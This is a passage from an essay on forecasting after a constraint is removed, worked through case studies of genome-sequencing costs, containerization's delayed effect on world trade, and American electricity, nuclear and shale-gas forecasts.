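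The cost could not have kept falling by 82 percent a year in any case. At that rate, a genome would have cost about a hundredth of a cent by 2022, far less than the tube that holds the sample.

Market power may also have slowed the decline. Illumina's machines quickly came to dominate. Costs levelled off in 2012, and in early 2013 the institute stopped collecting figures for two competing systems. In 2015 Illumina's HiSeq X Ten system cut the cost by two thirds within one quarter. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say the chemistry was largely unchanged and the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. The earlier plateau was therefore not a hard limit of the chemistry, though the new system may have taken those years to develop.

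Market power probably explains little of the difference between declines of 82 and 12 percent a year. If it were the main cause, prices should have fallen steeply again once competition returned, but even the lowest advertised price has fallen by only about 12 percent a year since 2022. In March 2026, *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026) put the price of a genome at $150 for Roche's new machine, perhaps about the same for Illumina, $100 for two other suppliers and $80 or less for Ultima. It also cites a calculation that Roche's machine could produce a less accurate genome for $30, so prices may still be well above costs. Market power probably does explain why buyers paid two or three times what they might have paid.

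The slowdown almost disappears when cost is plotted against cumulative output instead of time. The institute's centers increased their cumulative output 35-fold from 2001 to 2007, 871-fold from 2007 to 2011 and 41-fold from 2011 to 2022. With each doubling, the cost per genome fell by about 40 percent in the first period, 50 percent in the second and 40 percent in the third. A forecaster in 2007 who used the old experience curve and foresaw the growth in output would have predicted a cost of $51,000 for October 2011. That is about seven times the actual cost, but far closer than the $1.3 million predicted from the time trend.

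But that forecaster would have had to predict output, which depended on cost. The centers' budget peaked at $199 million and fell to $60 million by 2020. With a steady or shrinking budget, a center can produce much more sequence only if sequencing gets cheaper, so one cannot infer from the curve that experience caused the decline in cost.

### Where the cost went

Muir and colleagues warned in 2016 that the usual cost figures left out most of the work of interpreting a genome. The new sequencing machines were expensive to buy but cheap to run for each extra sample, which encouraged laboratories to sequence more. The costs of analysis were shifting the other way, because laboratories that rented computers over the Internet no longer had to buy machines but paid for every hour of computing. Software that matches reads to a reference genome had also sped up at roughly the pace of Moore's law,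 much more slowly than sequencing costs fell after 2008.

Recent cost estimates confirm the shift. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* (Osei Sekyere, 2025) puts the chemicals and other supplies for a human genome at about $200 to $600, and a fully interpreted clinical genome at about $3,400. Even if the supplies cost $600, making them ten times cheaper would reduce the cost of the clinical genome by only 16 percent. Kits for preparing samples can cost another $50 to $100, as much as the cheapest sequencing.

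Henkel, Aas and colleagues (2025), in *Microcosting Study of Genomic Profiling for Precision Cancer Medicine*, measured the cost of every step of a Norwegian hospital test that reads several hundred genes in a tumor. The test cost $2,944 per patient. Preparing the DNA for sequencing accounted for 34 percent of that, the sequencing step for 25 percent, interpretation for 12 percent and a meeting of specialists for 8 percent. Making the sequencing step free would therefore have cut the total by a quarter. A robot that prepared the samples saved only 2 percent at the volume the hospital planned, and processing 32 samples a week would have required more staff.

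Customers can now buy a simpler service for much less. Human Longevity (2026) sells a clinical-grade whole genome for $599. Raw sequencing currently costs $60 to $200, which would be a tenth to a third of that price.

### New drugs

Cheap sequencing has had much less effect on the number of new drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration approved about 23 a year from 2001 to 2007 and about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024, while sequencing became more than 10,000 times cheaper. The increase in approvals was already visible by 2012. Developing a drug usually takes ten years or more, so discoveries from cheap sequencing cannot have caused the early part of the rise.

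House and colleagues report that drug candidates with support from human genetics are 63 percent more likely to win approval than those without it. If genetic support caused the whole difference, extending it from no candidates to all of them would yield 63 percent more drugs from the same number of candidates. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because some candidates had genetic support long before sequencing was cheap, and companies may choose genetically supported candidates partly for other strengths.

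Cheaper sequencing also does not speed up the slowest steps in producing medicines. A genome can suggest which protein a drug should target, but researchers still have to find a safe molecule that acts on it and test that molecule in patients for years. Sequencing was therefore probably never the main constraint on producing medicines, although it was the binding constraint on reading genomes.

### What each view would have forecast

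The table shows what three simple rules would have predicted if applied at different dates. Each rule starts from the latest cost at that date and continues a past rate of decline. The last rule uses only data since October 2007 for the 2010 forecast and since October 2011 for the 2015 forecast.

| Forecast made | Forecast for | Average rate since 2001 | Rate before 2008 | Rate since the latest break | Actual |
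|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | October 2012 | $850,000 | $850,000 | no break yet | $6,618 |
| October 2010 | October 2015 | $338 | $3,460 | $3 | $1,245 |
| October 2015 | May 2022 | $6 | $76 | $61 | $525 |

The cost record up to 2007 showed no sign of the coming fall. A random walk with drift and the usual yearly variation would have given a 95 percent range of about $290,000 to $2.5 million for 2012. Allowing for breaks at 0.1 percent a year, the rate AI Impacts found for large jumps, would have raised the chance of a surprise by about half a percentage point. That was the right kind of warning to include, but the increase would have been too small to change anyone's plans.

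Knowing the mechanism helped far more. The new machines were already on sale, and Watson's genome had cost a fraction of the institute's figure. A steady decline from the institute's 2009 target to its 2014 target would have put the cost at $6,300 in October 2012, almost exactly the actual figure. Some of this was luck, because research agencies miss many of their ambitious targets, and earlier predictions of when a genome would cost $1,000 had been too optimistic.

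Restarting the trend would have improved the forecast quickly, but not for long. In the four quarterly figures of 2008, the old trend missed by 0.7, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.6 in natural logarithms. Errors that grow this steadily indicate a change in slope, and two of them would have been enough to detect it. A forecaster who restarted in October 2008 would have predicted a cost of $16,000 for October 2009. The actual cost was $70,000, and the old trend gave $3 million. For October 2011, the restarted trend would have given $38, which was about 200 times too low, while the old trend was 168 times too high.

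By 2010 the best simple rule was to start from the new cost level and apply the old rate of decline, which gave a forecast less than three times too high. A forecaster who gave even odds to the old and new rates would have expected a cost between $3 and $3,460. That range includes the actual cost but is too wide to be of much use in planning a laboratory. People who knew the machines predicted the cost level better than the date it would be reached. The $1,000 genome that Wakelin predicted arrived a few years late, but $1,000 was much closer to the actual 2015 cost than the $3 forecast from the new rate.

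All three rules, applied in 2015, gave forecasts for 2022 that were too low. The rate from before 2008 came closest, but its forecast of $76 was about a seventh of the actual $525. Restarting from 2011 did slightly worse because its estimated slope included the sudden drop from the HiSeq X Ten. A forecaster who knew that one new system had caused the drop could have treated it as a level shift and continued the 16 percent yearly decline that preceded it, which gives a much closer forecast of $396.

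Stephens and colleagues also modelled causes in 2015, but this was not enough by itself. They saw that costs would have to fall much further and that analysis would be a bottleneck, and still projected at least 100 million genomes. Their model of supply was reasonable, but they based their estimate of demand on little more than governments' plans and the comparison with the Internet.

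## How long the effects take to appear: container shipping

Sequencing costs fell within months of the switch to new machines, but the drugs that cheap sequencing might lead to take ten years or more to develop. During such a delay, a forecaster knows that a constraint has gone but sees no change in the series that matters. The first container shipping voyage took place in 1956, and economists still disagree about whether trade responded in the late 1960s or a decade later.

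### Loading a ship by hand

Before containers, dockworkers moved sacks, barrels and crates on and off ships piece by piece, and a ship often spent two thirds of its working time in port. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) cites a 1964 estimate of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France. Port costs were the largest share, at 49 percent of the total, compared with 27 percent for land transport and 24 percent for the ocean voyage.

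American researchers recognized this constraint in the 1950s. An early study of a single ship, the S.S. Warrior, identified loading as one of the stages with the most room for improvement. Its sequel, the Maritime Cargo Transportation Conference's *Cargo Ship Loading*, measured how much ports could improve using the existing method.

On April 26, 1956, the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 truck-sized boxes from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker, the Ideal-X. According to Make Tech Easier, loading them cost less than 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo. Both figures are widely repeated, but McLean's own staff estimated the lower one for a single voyage, and it excludes the cost of the boxes, the cranes and the converted ship.

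A later comparison makes a very large saving in labor plausible. The consulting firm McKinsey found that European dockworkers handled 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 and 30 tons an hour at container terminals in 1970–71, so each ton took 94 percent less labor. The cost of the whole journey fell by much less, because loading was only part of it.

### What else had to change

A box that fits only one company's ships and cranes saves little on a journey that involves several companies. The table lists the main changes that containers needed before they could affect world trade.

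| What had to change | When |
|---|---|
| Cranes | First purpose-built container crane in January 1959 |
| Ships | Purpose-built container ships from the 1960s |
| Box sizes | American standard in 1961, international standard in 1964 |
| Strength and lifting fittings | International standards in 1965 |
| Dock labor agreements | Pacific coast in 1960, 1966 and 1972; New York in 1966 |
| International services | First transatlantic services in 1966 |
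| Ports and rail terminals | 122 of 157 countries equipped between 1966 and 1983 |
| American regulation | Looser rules for trucks and railways in 1980, and for shipping contracts in 1984 |
| Factories and suppliers | Just-in-time production and longer supply chains, mainly from the 1980s |

Early companies chose box sizes to suit their own routes. The first ships built to carry only containers used 35-foot boxes, the longest that trucks could pull on American highways, while the Pacific line Matson began its Hawaii service in 1958 with 24-foot boxes, according to Marine Link. Once sizes were standard, leasing companies could buy large fleets of boxes and rent them out, so shippers no longer had to own their own.

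*A Gamble That Changed the World*, in the Los Angeles Times, recounts that McLean had to sell the trucking firm he had spent twenty years building before he could run a shipping line, because regulation kept the two businesses separate. Many ports and unions also resisted containers. Levinson's *The Box* describes more than a decade of conflict and argues that it took the Vietnam War to prove the container's value. By 1970, half of American military cargo on the most important routes to Vietnam traveled in containers. McLean's ships initially returned with the containers empty, so Asian exporters could start using them cheaply.

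Containers spread quickly for a transport technology. They reached half of the world's countries in about 20 years, while freight railways took 79. Once a country had the equipment, its shippers switched quickly. In Britain, the share of suitable cargo shipped in containers rose from 20 percent in 1967 to about 80 percent in 1973.

Firms took longer to reorganize production. Frontier Economics explains that more reliable shipping allowed manufacturers to hold smaller stocks and buy parts from distant specialists instead of making everything themselves. A factory first has to find those suppliers, and it may already own machines that make the same parts.

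### Estimating the effect on trade

Bernhofen and colleagues, whose study appeared in a journal in 2016, used trade among 157 countries from 1962 to 1990, divided into about 500 kinds of goods. They recorded when each country first handled containers at a port or railway terminal, and counted a pair of countries as containerized once both had done so. They then compared growth in trade over steps of about five years:

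growth in log trade = β₁ × (pair adopts) + β₂ × (pair adopts and product fits in a container) + other factors

The coefficient β₁ compares pairs that had adopted containers with pairs that had not. β₂ measures any additional growth in goods that fit in containers, based on a list German engineers drew up in 1968, compared with goods that don't, such as assembled cars. The other factors include trade agreements and a separate allowance for each country and each product in every period. Further terms measure effects that appear five to fifteen years after adoption.

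| | 22 rich countries | All 157 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in trade in the first five years | 168% | 271% |
| Total gain after 15 years | 1,240% | 900% |
| Extra gain for goods that fit in containers | 17%, within five years | 14%, after five to fifteen years |
| Extra growth in the five years before adoption | none detected | 35% |

The total gains are far larger than the study's estimates for regional trade agreements (68 percent) and joint membership of the GATT, the main international agreement on tariffs (194 percent). They are too large to be the container's effect on total world trade, which grew only about sevenfold from all causes between the early 1960s and 1990. The study weights every trade flow equally, and half of the flows were worth less than $78,000, so small that a tenfold increase in one hardly affects the total.

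The last row of the table shows that, across all countries, trade was already growing unusually fast before a pair of countries adopted containers, so some countries probably built container ports because their trade was growing. Bernhofen and colleagues therefore advise caution about concluding that containers caused the later growth. For rich countries, the main version of the analysis finds no unusual growth before adoption, but at least one alternative version does.

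Another weakness of the rich-country estimate is that only six of its 231 country pairs identify β₁. By the study's own dates, the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had containers by 1967, and all of the 22 countries except Iceland had them by 1972. As a result, 204 pairs adopted in the same five-year step. Iceland's 21 pairs all adopted together later, and the allowance for Iceland in that period absorbs their effect. That leaves the six pairs among the first four countries, so anything else that made trade among them unusual would distort the result.

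The comparison between products is more convincing, since a cause that affects all of a country's trade cannot explain why some goods gained more than others. But if containers also helped trade in other goods, such as by relieving crowded ports, this comparison understates the full effect. Removing products whose classification was contradicted by later shipping data raised the extra gain for rich countries to 85 percent over ten years. In that version, though, trade in goods that fit in containers already seemed to be growing faster before adoption.

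The results also changed considerably before publication. In an earlier version, Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2013) reported a gain of 790 percent over 20 years among rich countries for goods suited to containers. They had added up the percentage gains for four periods, whereas compounding them would have given a 65-fold increase. They also found no significant difference between goods that fit in containers and goods that didn't. The often-quoted gain of 320 percent in five years comes from this version, and the published figure is 168 percent.

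### Freight rates during the same years

*Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization* (Hummels, 2007) reports that ocean shipping was not much cheaper, as a share of the value of the goods, than in the 1950s. Increases in other costs had largely canceled the gains from technology such as containers. Oil prices, for example, rose by more than 650 percent between 1972 and 1980.

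Representative official figures on freight costs for the United States begin only in 1974, when containers were already common. *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman 2021) covers earlier years using a little-used government survey. Freight fell from 10 percent of the value of American imports in 1965 to 6.7 percent in 1973, but most of the drop came by 1966, before containers had spread. Between 1966 and 1970, freight costs fell least for the goods best suited to containers.

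Much of the early saving went to dockworkers. The New York union negotiated a guaranteed annual income that, from 1966, paid its members for at least 1,400 hours a year even if there was no work. Pacific dockworkers agreed to looser work rules in 1960 in return for payments, which increased in 1966, and gained a guaranteed income in 1972. The ports had little competition, and one union represented all the dockworkers on each coast, so shippers could not avoid these costs by using a nearby port.

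In New York, tons handled per hour of work rose 136 percent between 1966 and 1975. If hourly labor costs had stayed the same after inflation, labor cost per ton would have fallen 58 percent. Wages per ton fell 45 percent, but total labor cost per ton, including benefits, fell only 14 percent. The Pacific coast fits this explanation less well, because labor cost per ton there fell 37 percent between 1966 and 1970, about as much as the rise in productivity would imply.

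New dockworkers did not qualify for the compensation, so its cost shrank as the older ones retired. Freight costs fell from the late 1970s onward. The table compares Bridgman's figures for the two periods.

| | 1967–73 | 1973–88 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in tariffs (percentage points) | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Fall in freight costs (percentage points) | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Growth in American exports relative to goods output | 34% | 33% |

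The Kennedy Round of international tariff cuts took effect between 1967 and 1972. In the United States, the cuts were largest for manufactured goods, which also tend to fit in containers. On this account, the tariff cuts explain most of the early growth in trade, and containers began to matter about a decade after they were first used internationally.

### How trade could grow while freight rates did not fall

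Both sets of findings can be partly right, because freight rates leave out some of what shippers gained. By McKinsey's figures for trade between Europe and Australia, containers cut the journey from 70 days to 34. Cargo was worth about £60 a ton, so the faster journey saved about £1 a ton in the cost of financing goods at sea. Containers also reduced theft and damage, which lowered insurance by another £0.20 a ton. Together these savings came to 2 percent of the cargo's value. Door-to-door shipping could also reduce the cost of moving goods on land, which ocean rates do not include.

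In Bridgman's trade model, a 1 percent fall in the delivered cost of goods raises trade by about 7 percent, so a 2 percent saving would raise it by up to 15 percent. This is close to the 14 to 17 percent that Bernhofen and colleagues found in their main comparison of products. The match is partly luck, because the Australian route is unusually long and Bridgman chose the model's response to fit the total growth of American exports. Still, it shows that trade can grow modestly without cheaper freight.

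The estimates based on the timing of adoption are much harder to reconcile with flat freight rates. A 1,240 percent gain would require delivered costs to fall by about 31 percent, three times the entire freight cost of American imports in 1965. The product comparison is therefore the better guide to the size of the effect, although it leaves the timing uncertain. The extra gain came within five years among rich countries but took longer across all countries.

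### What people expected at the time

Economists and planners usually underestimated the container's effect on trade. In the late 1950s Benjamin Chinitz of Harvard predicted that containers would help New York's factories by making it cheaper for them to ship goods to the South. He expected no effect on the region's clothing industry because transport costs mattered little to it. Instead, cheap shipping helped expose both the factories and the clothing industry to foreign competition. Levinson writes that factories in Malaysia could eventually deliver blouses to a Manhattan department store more cheaply than workshops in the nearby garment district.

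Many studies in the 1960s assumed that imports and exports would follow existing trends while cargo gradually moved into containers, according to a passage from Levinson that Bernhofen and colleagues quote. Cargo did move into containers, in only about six years in Britain, but total trade also grew faster in the early 1970s than before. If Bridgman is right, the studies were wrong at first mainly because they left out the effect of tariff cuts, and only later because they left out the effect of containers.

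Pacific employers and dockworkers did not discuss containers in their 1960 negotiations, because they saw them as a specialized technology for domestic routes. Some ports spent heavily on traditional piers, hoping containers would be a passing fad. London and Liverpool, which had handled most of Britain's trade for centuries, lost their leading position to the container ports of Tilbury and Felixstowe.

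### Electric motors in factories

The economist Paul David described an even longer delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. Productivity growth in manufacturing increased sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of the increase to the spread of electric motors.

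At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. Machines still had to stand close to the shafts, often on several floors, and the shafts had to turn even when few machines were in use. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this often meant building a new factory, which made little sense while the old one was still profitable.

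David compared computers to electricity in response to economists who wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. American productivity growth picked up from 1996, six years after the article, which made the comparison look prescient. But David chose electricity after it was well known to have succeeded. A technology that never fulfills its promise can look the same in its first twenty years, so the electric motor shows only that a long delay is possible.

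### When the series has not moved

How much a forecaster should learn from a flat series depends on how soon the effect was likely to appear. Suppose the forecaster initially assigns a 50 percent chance that removing a constraint will eventually change the trend. The table uses invented figures for a slow process like containerization to show how that probability falls as time passes without a change.

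| Years without a visible effect | Chance a real effect would have appeared by then | Remaining probability of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 47% |
| 10 | 25% | 43% |
| 15 | 50% | 33% |
| 20 | 80% | 17% |

If no effect has appeared after five years, the forecast hardly changes, but after twenty years an effect is unlikely. The forecaster should write down the middle column in advance, because otherwise they can always explain a failed forecast by claiming that the delay is longer than expected.

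After a constraint is removed, the old trend is usually still the best forecast for the next few years, but a long-range forecast should include a substantial chance of change. The difference matters most for investments that are expensive to reverse. A port authority in 1966 could reasonably have expected freight rates to stay the same until 1970, but a traditional pier had to earn back its cost over decades.

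The forecaster can also track the steps between the removed constraint and the final outcome. For containers, the final outcome is trade, and the earlier steps are the share of cargo in boxes, tons handled per hour, labor cost per ton and freight rates. By 1975 the first two had risen sharply in New York, but total labor cost per ton had barely fallen. The gap between wages and total labor cost showed that payments to existing dockworkers were using up much of the saving. Years before the change appeared in freight rates, union membership records and retirement ages would have helped a forecaster estimate when those payments would shrink, but not predict the price of oil, which also affects freight rates.

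## How soon another constraint takes over: cheap energy

A forecaster who has recognized a new trend still needs to know how long it will last. In the invented laboratory's steeper case, fast growth ended after about fifteen years, when analysis caught up with sequencing. Three real cases come from American energy: the long boom in electricity use after the Second World War; nuclear power, which never delivered the very cheap electricity its supporters forecast; and shale gas.

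### Falling prices and growing demand

For most of the twentieth century, Americans doubled their use of electricity about every ten years, or about 7 percent growth a year. According to *Fifteen years later* (Hirsh, 2013), state-regulated monopolies could build ever larger and more advanced power stations, which lowered the cost of each unit of electricity. Lower prices encouraged households to buy appliances and factories to install motors, and the extra demand justified still larger stations.

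Economists' estimates of how demand responds to income and prices appear in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Over the long run they imply roughly

growth in demand = growth in the economy − e × growth in electricity prices + 0.2 × growth in gas prices

where e is between 0.5 and 1, and all prices are adjusted for inflation. Suppose the economy grows 4 percent a year, gas prices are steady and electricity prices fall 3 percent a year. Demand then grows 5.5 to 7 percent. If electricity prices rise 4 percent a year instead, demand grows by 2 percent at most. Cheap electricity alone isn't enough to keep demand growing at the old rate, because the price has to keep falling.

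Prices stopped falling around 1970. Hirsh traces this to the late 1960s, when generating technology stopped improving, which left power companies with no way to offset higher costs when fuel prices soared in 1973. From 1970 to 1982, electricity prices rose about 4 percent a year after inflation. Sales growth fell from 7.5 percent a year in 1963–73 to 2.6 percent in 1973–93, according to the American Physical Society.

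Growth in demand had also been slowing since well before the oil crisis. Faruqui and Shultz (2012), in *Demand Growth and the New Normal*, put it at 9.86 percent a year in the 1950s. By the 2000s it was 0.85 percent a year.

### Ten-year forecasts after 1973

Most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand by extending the past trend, without considering prices or the economy. Regional forecasts made in 1973 put growth in peak demand at between 6.3 and 10 percent a year until 1979, according to *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA).

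The next table uses the industry's ten-year forecasts from *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (1994), by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). The last column gives growth in electricity sales over the following ten years. The forecasts appear to be for summer peak demand, not total sales, so the comparison is approximate.

| Forecast made | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year |
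|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 1989 | 1.9% | 2.3% |

On a chart, the successive forecasts spread out like a fan, each flatter than the last. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) is named after this pattern and the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which collects the forecasts. The industry took about ten years after the break to forecast the right growth rate, and its forecasts then became slightly too low.

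A forecast based only on data from after 1973 would have been much more accurate than the industry's. Sales grew 3.3 percent a year from 1973 to 1977, so extending that trend in 1977 would have given a forecast one percentage point too high, while the industry's was more than three points too high. The advantage shrank as the industry lowered its forecasts. By 1981 the forecast from post-1973 data was 2.9 percent a year and the industry's was 3.4 percent.

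### Why the forecasts stayed high

Sales fell in 1974 and again in 1982, both recession years, so a forecaster could reasonably expect growth to recover afterwards. Utilities also had a legal duty to supply their customers, and a forecast that was too low could lead to blackouts.

*NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, suggests that the industry did not foresee the economic slowdown. It adds that the industry either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would respond to them.

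A forecaster who measured that response soon after the price increase would have missed most of it, because most of it came late. A family that gets a higher bill can turn off some lights at once, but it replaces its refrigerator only when the old one wears out. OTA estimates that a 1 percent price increase lowers demand by 0.1 to 0.2 percent in the short run and by 0.5 to 1 percent in the long run. Prices rose by about 60 percent from 1970 to 1982, which would lower demand by 5 to 9 percent in the short run and by 21 to 38 percent in the long run. As late as 1984, OTA could find no published estimate of the long-run response that used data from after 1972, and nobody knew whether the long run meant four years or more than ten.

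### The plants ordered on the forecasts

Power stations took so long to build that utilities had to order them years before they could check the forecasts. Despite many cancellations, generating capacity rose by almost half between 1973 and 1982. The reserve margin, the percentage by which available capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from about 21 percent to a high of about 37 percent.

By the end of 1982 utilities had canceled 100 nuclear reactors, which made up 45 percent of all the nuclear capacity they had ordered. They had spent about $10 billion on them, nearly 7 percent of what they spent on building power stations in those years. For about half of the reactors, utilities cited lower demand forecasts, often together with changing regulations or trouble raising money.

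The $10 billion is only a rough measure of what the bad forecasts cost. It leaves out the stations that utilities finished and then barely needed. On the other hand, the EIA thought many of the canceled reactors would have been worth completing even with demand growing slowly, because they would have replaced stations that burned expensive oil and gas.

### Nuclear power and the cost of fuel

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". There was good reason to expect cheap fuel, since a small amount of uranium can replace a trainload of coal. But utilities spent only 15 percent of their revenue on fuel in 1967, according to the EIA's figures, so free fuel could have cut the average bill by no more than 15 percent, even if reactors had cost no more to build and run than coal plants.

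The rest of the promise depended on cheap construction, for which there was little evidence. Between 1963 and 1966, manufacturers sold about a dozen reactors at guaranteed prices and lost heavily, but buyers took those prices as a guide to future costs. Utilities then ordered reactors several times larger than any in operation, expecting them to cost less per unit of output. Several early reactors had already gone far over budget, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. Coal was also getting cheaper, because mining companies had begun to ship it in trains that carried nothing else.

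Adjusted for inflation, reactors scheduled for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971. The cost of coal plants tripled. The American Physical Society blames nuclear power's rising cost on long construction times, frequent outages, larger staffs and design changes to meet tighter safety standards.

Delay was especially expensive because utilities built reactors with borrowed money. If a utility spends evenly throughout construction and pays 10 percent interest, the interest adds about 30 percent to the cost over five years and about 72 percent over ten. Borrowing was also getting harder. Almost 80 percent of utilities had one of the top two credit ratings in 1970, but fewer than a quarter did by 1981.

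Nuclear fuel was cheap, and this became more valuable as other fuels became more expensive. By 1979 utilities were spending a third of their revenue on fuel. But reactors needed much more capital, which was already a large part of the cost of electricity. In 1982 the EIA estimated that new reactors would be clearly cheaper than new coal plants in only two regions, New England and the South Atlantic.

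### Shale gas

Official forecasters made the opposite error with shale gas, expecting gas to be scarce when it became abundant. Geologists had long known that shale contains gas, but the rock's pores are so small and poorly connected that little gas flows into an ordinary well. A vertical well also passes through only the thickness of the layer, often less than a hundred meters.

Companies solved the problem by combining two existing techniques. Drillers turned the well sideways and continued for a kilometer or more inside the shale. They then pumped in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock, a process called hydraulic fracturing. The sand holds the cracks open so that gas can flow out. A Texas company, Mitchell Energy, found a cheap fracturing mixture in the late 1990s, and horizontal wells spread in the following decade.

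In early 2005 the EIA still expected the United States to need much more imported gas. The table compares its forecast for 2025 with rounded actual figures.

| | Forecast for 2025 | Actual in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Production (trillion cubic feet) | 22 | 39 |
| Trade (trillion cubic feet) | net imports of nearly 9 | net exports of more than 5 |
| Price per thousand cubic feet, in 2025 dollars | about $8 | about $3.50 |

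Companies investing their own money made the same mistake. The Sabine Pass terminal in Louisiana opened in 2008 to import liquefied natural gas. Its owner later added equipment to liquefy American gas, and the terminal exported its first cargo in 2016.

The EIA was slow to catch up even after the boom began. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) reports that from the late 2000s, production grew faster than in nearly all the agency's projections. In some years production even exceeded a scenario meant to allow for surprises, which assumed plentiful gas and rapid technical progress.

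### What limited gas next

Gas production grew nearly 5 percent a year from 2008 to 2019 and about 2.5 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. The fast phase lasted about eleven years, and several constraints took over at different times and places.

The first new constraint was a lack of customers. Companies were producing more gas than Americans wanted at the old price, so the average price fell from almost $9 in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012. Power companies then burned more gas and less coal, and exporters built liquefaction plants, each of which took years and cost billions of dollars.

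Pipelines became the main limit in some regions. In 2024, the price of gas at the Waha trading hub in West Texas was often negative. Producers there were drilling mainly for oil, but gas came up with it, and when the pipelines were full they had to pay someone to take the gas. The price difference between the two ends of a pipeline, minus the cost of moving the gas, is a direct estimate of λ, the gain from loosening a constraint slightly, in this case by adding a little pipeline capacity. New pipelines were slow to build. The Mountain Valley Pipeline from West Virginia to Virginia opened in 2024, more than five years late and at over twice its original cost.

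Investors' willingness to fund drilling was a less visible limit, and a forecast based on geology alone would have missed it. A shale well's output typically falls by more than half in its first year, so companies have to keep drilling just to maintain production. During most of the 2010s they spent more than they earned and relied on lenders and shareholders for the rest. After several crashes in energy prices, shareholders demanded dividends instead, and companies became slower to drill when prices rose.

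### Electricity demand grows again

American electricity sales were slightly lower in 2020 than in 2007. Since then they have grown by close to 2 percent a year, partly because of new data centers. That is far slower than in the 1960s, but equipment makers had adjusted to years of flat demand. By 2025 buyers of large gas turbines and transformers faced waits of several years, which limited how much cheap gas could help. Many new power stations were also waiting for permission to connect to the grid.

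Spare capacity can run out suddenly, as recent electricity prices show. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power stations to be available when needed. The payment rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for the following year, partly because of new auction rules, and then hit a cap of about $330 in the next two auctions. Households are paying more too. Synapse Energy Economics' *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* reports that the EIA's 2026 outlook projects a household price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2026, up from 15 cents in the previous edition.

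### The record of long-range energy forecasts

Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, compared forecasts of total American energy use in 2000 with the actual figure, 103 exajoules (103 billion billion joules).

| Forecast | Method | Forecast for 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Economic and technical analysis | 141 | +37% |
| Last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo | Trend | 201 | +95% |
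| Official revision, 1975 | Trend, adjusted for higher prices | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Economic model | 168 | +63% |

The oldest forecast was the closest because two errors offset each other. It underestimated growth in the 1960s and overestimated growth in the 1970s, which left its figure for 1980 about right.

The most instructive forecast is from 1979, when Hudson and Jorgenson assumed energy prices close to the actual prices of 2000 but still overestimated energy use by more than 60 percent. Later researchers could get the right answer from models of this kind only by using prices several times higher than the actual ones. The models therefore failed mainly because they did not allow for how much more efficient cars, buildings and factories would become, rather than because they misjudged prices.

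Craig and colleagues found one forecast that was almost exactly right about total US energy use in 2000. It came from a scenario the physicist Amory Lovins described in the 1970s, in which Americans used energy much more efficiently. But in his scenario energy use was falling by 2000, while actual use grew 1.7 percent a year in the 1990s. Lovins had also meant to show what was possible rather than likely. In 2000 the energy scholar Vaclav Smil reviewed a century of long-range energy forecasts and concluded that nearly all had failed.

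The EIA's regular reviews of its own forecasts show much smaller errors. The *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* (2005) gives average errors of 2.1 percent for total energy use, 2.4 percent for electricity sales and 6.5 percent for gas consumption. But these averages combine forecasts for the next year or two, which are easy, with forecasts for many years ahead.

Prices were much harder to forecast than quantities. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* reports an average error of 63.5 percent for gas prices at the well in one set of forecasts and 28.9 percent in another. When customers barely respond to prices at first, a small shortage raises prices sharply. If demand falls by only 0.1 to 0.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, prices must rise by roughly 25 to 50 percent to close a 5 percent shortage. A forecaster can therefore be nearly right about quantities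 and still fail to foresee that a constraint will bind.

Percentage errors can also mislead in the other direction. The EIA notes that its average error for net gas imports rose sharply as imports approached zero. A forecast of 3 trillion cubic feet is 200 percent too high if the actual figure is 1 trillion, and 2,900 percent too high if it is 0.1 trillion.

Some of the bias in the EIA's forecasts is deliberate. The main scenario assumes that current laws stay the same, but new laws have usually reduced energy use. Across editions of the forecast, projected energy use has been higher than actual use. An estimate of the most likely outcome should adjust the main scenario for this bias.

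### Calculating when spare capacity runs out

To find the next constraint, a forecaster can list the inputs that growth requires, estimate how much of each is idle, and calculate when growth will use it up. The input that runs out first is the likeliest constraint. If S is available capacity divided by the capacity needed today, then

years left = log S / (log(1 + g) − log(1 + h))

where g is the yearly growth of demand and h is the yearly growth of capacity.

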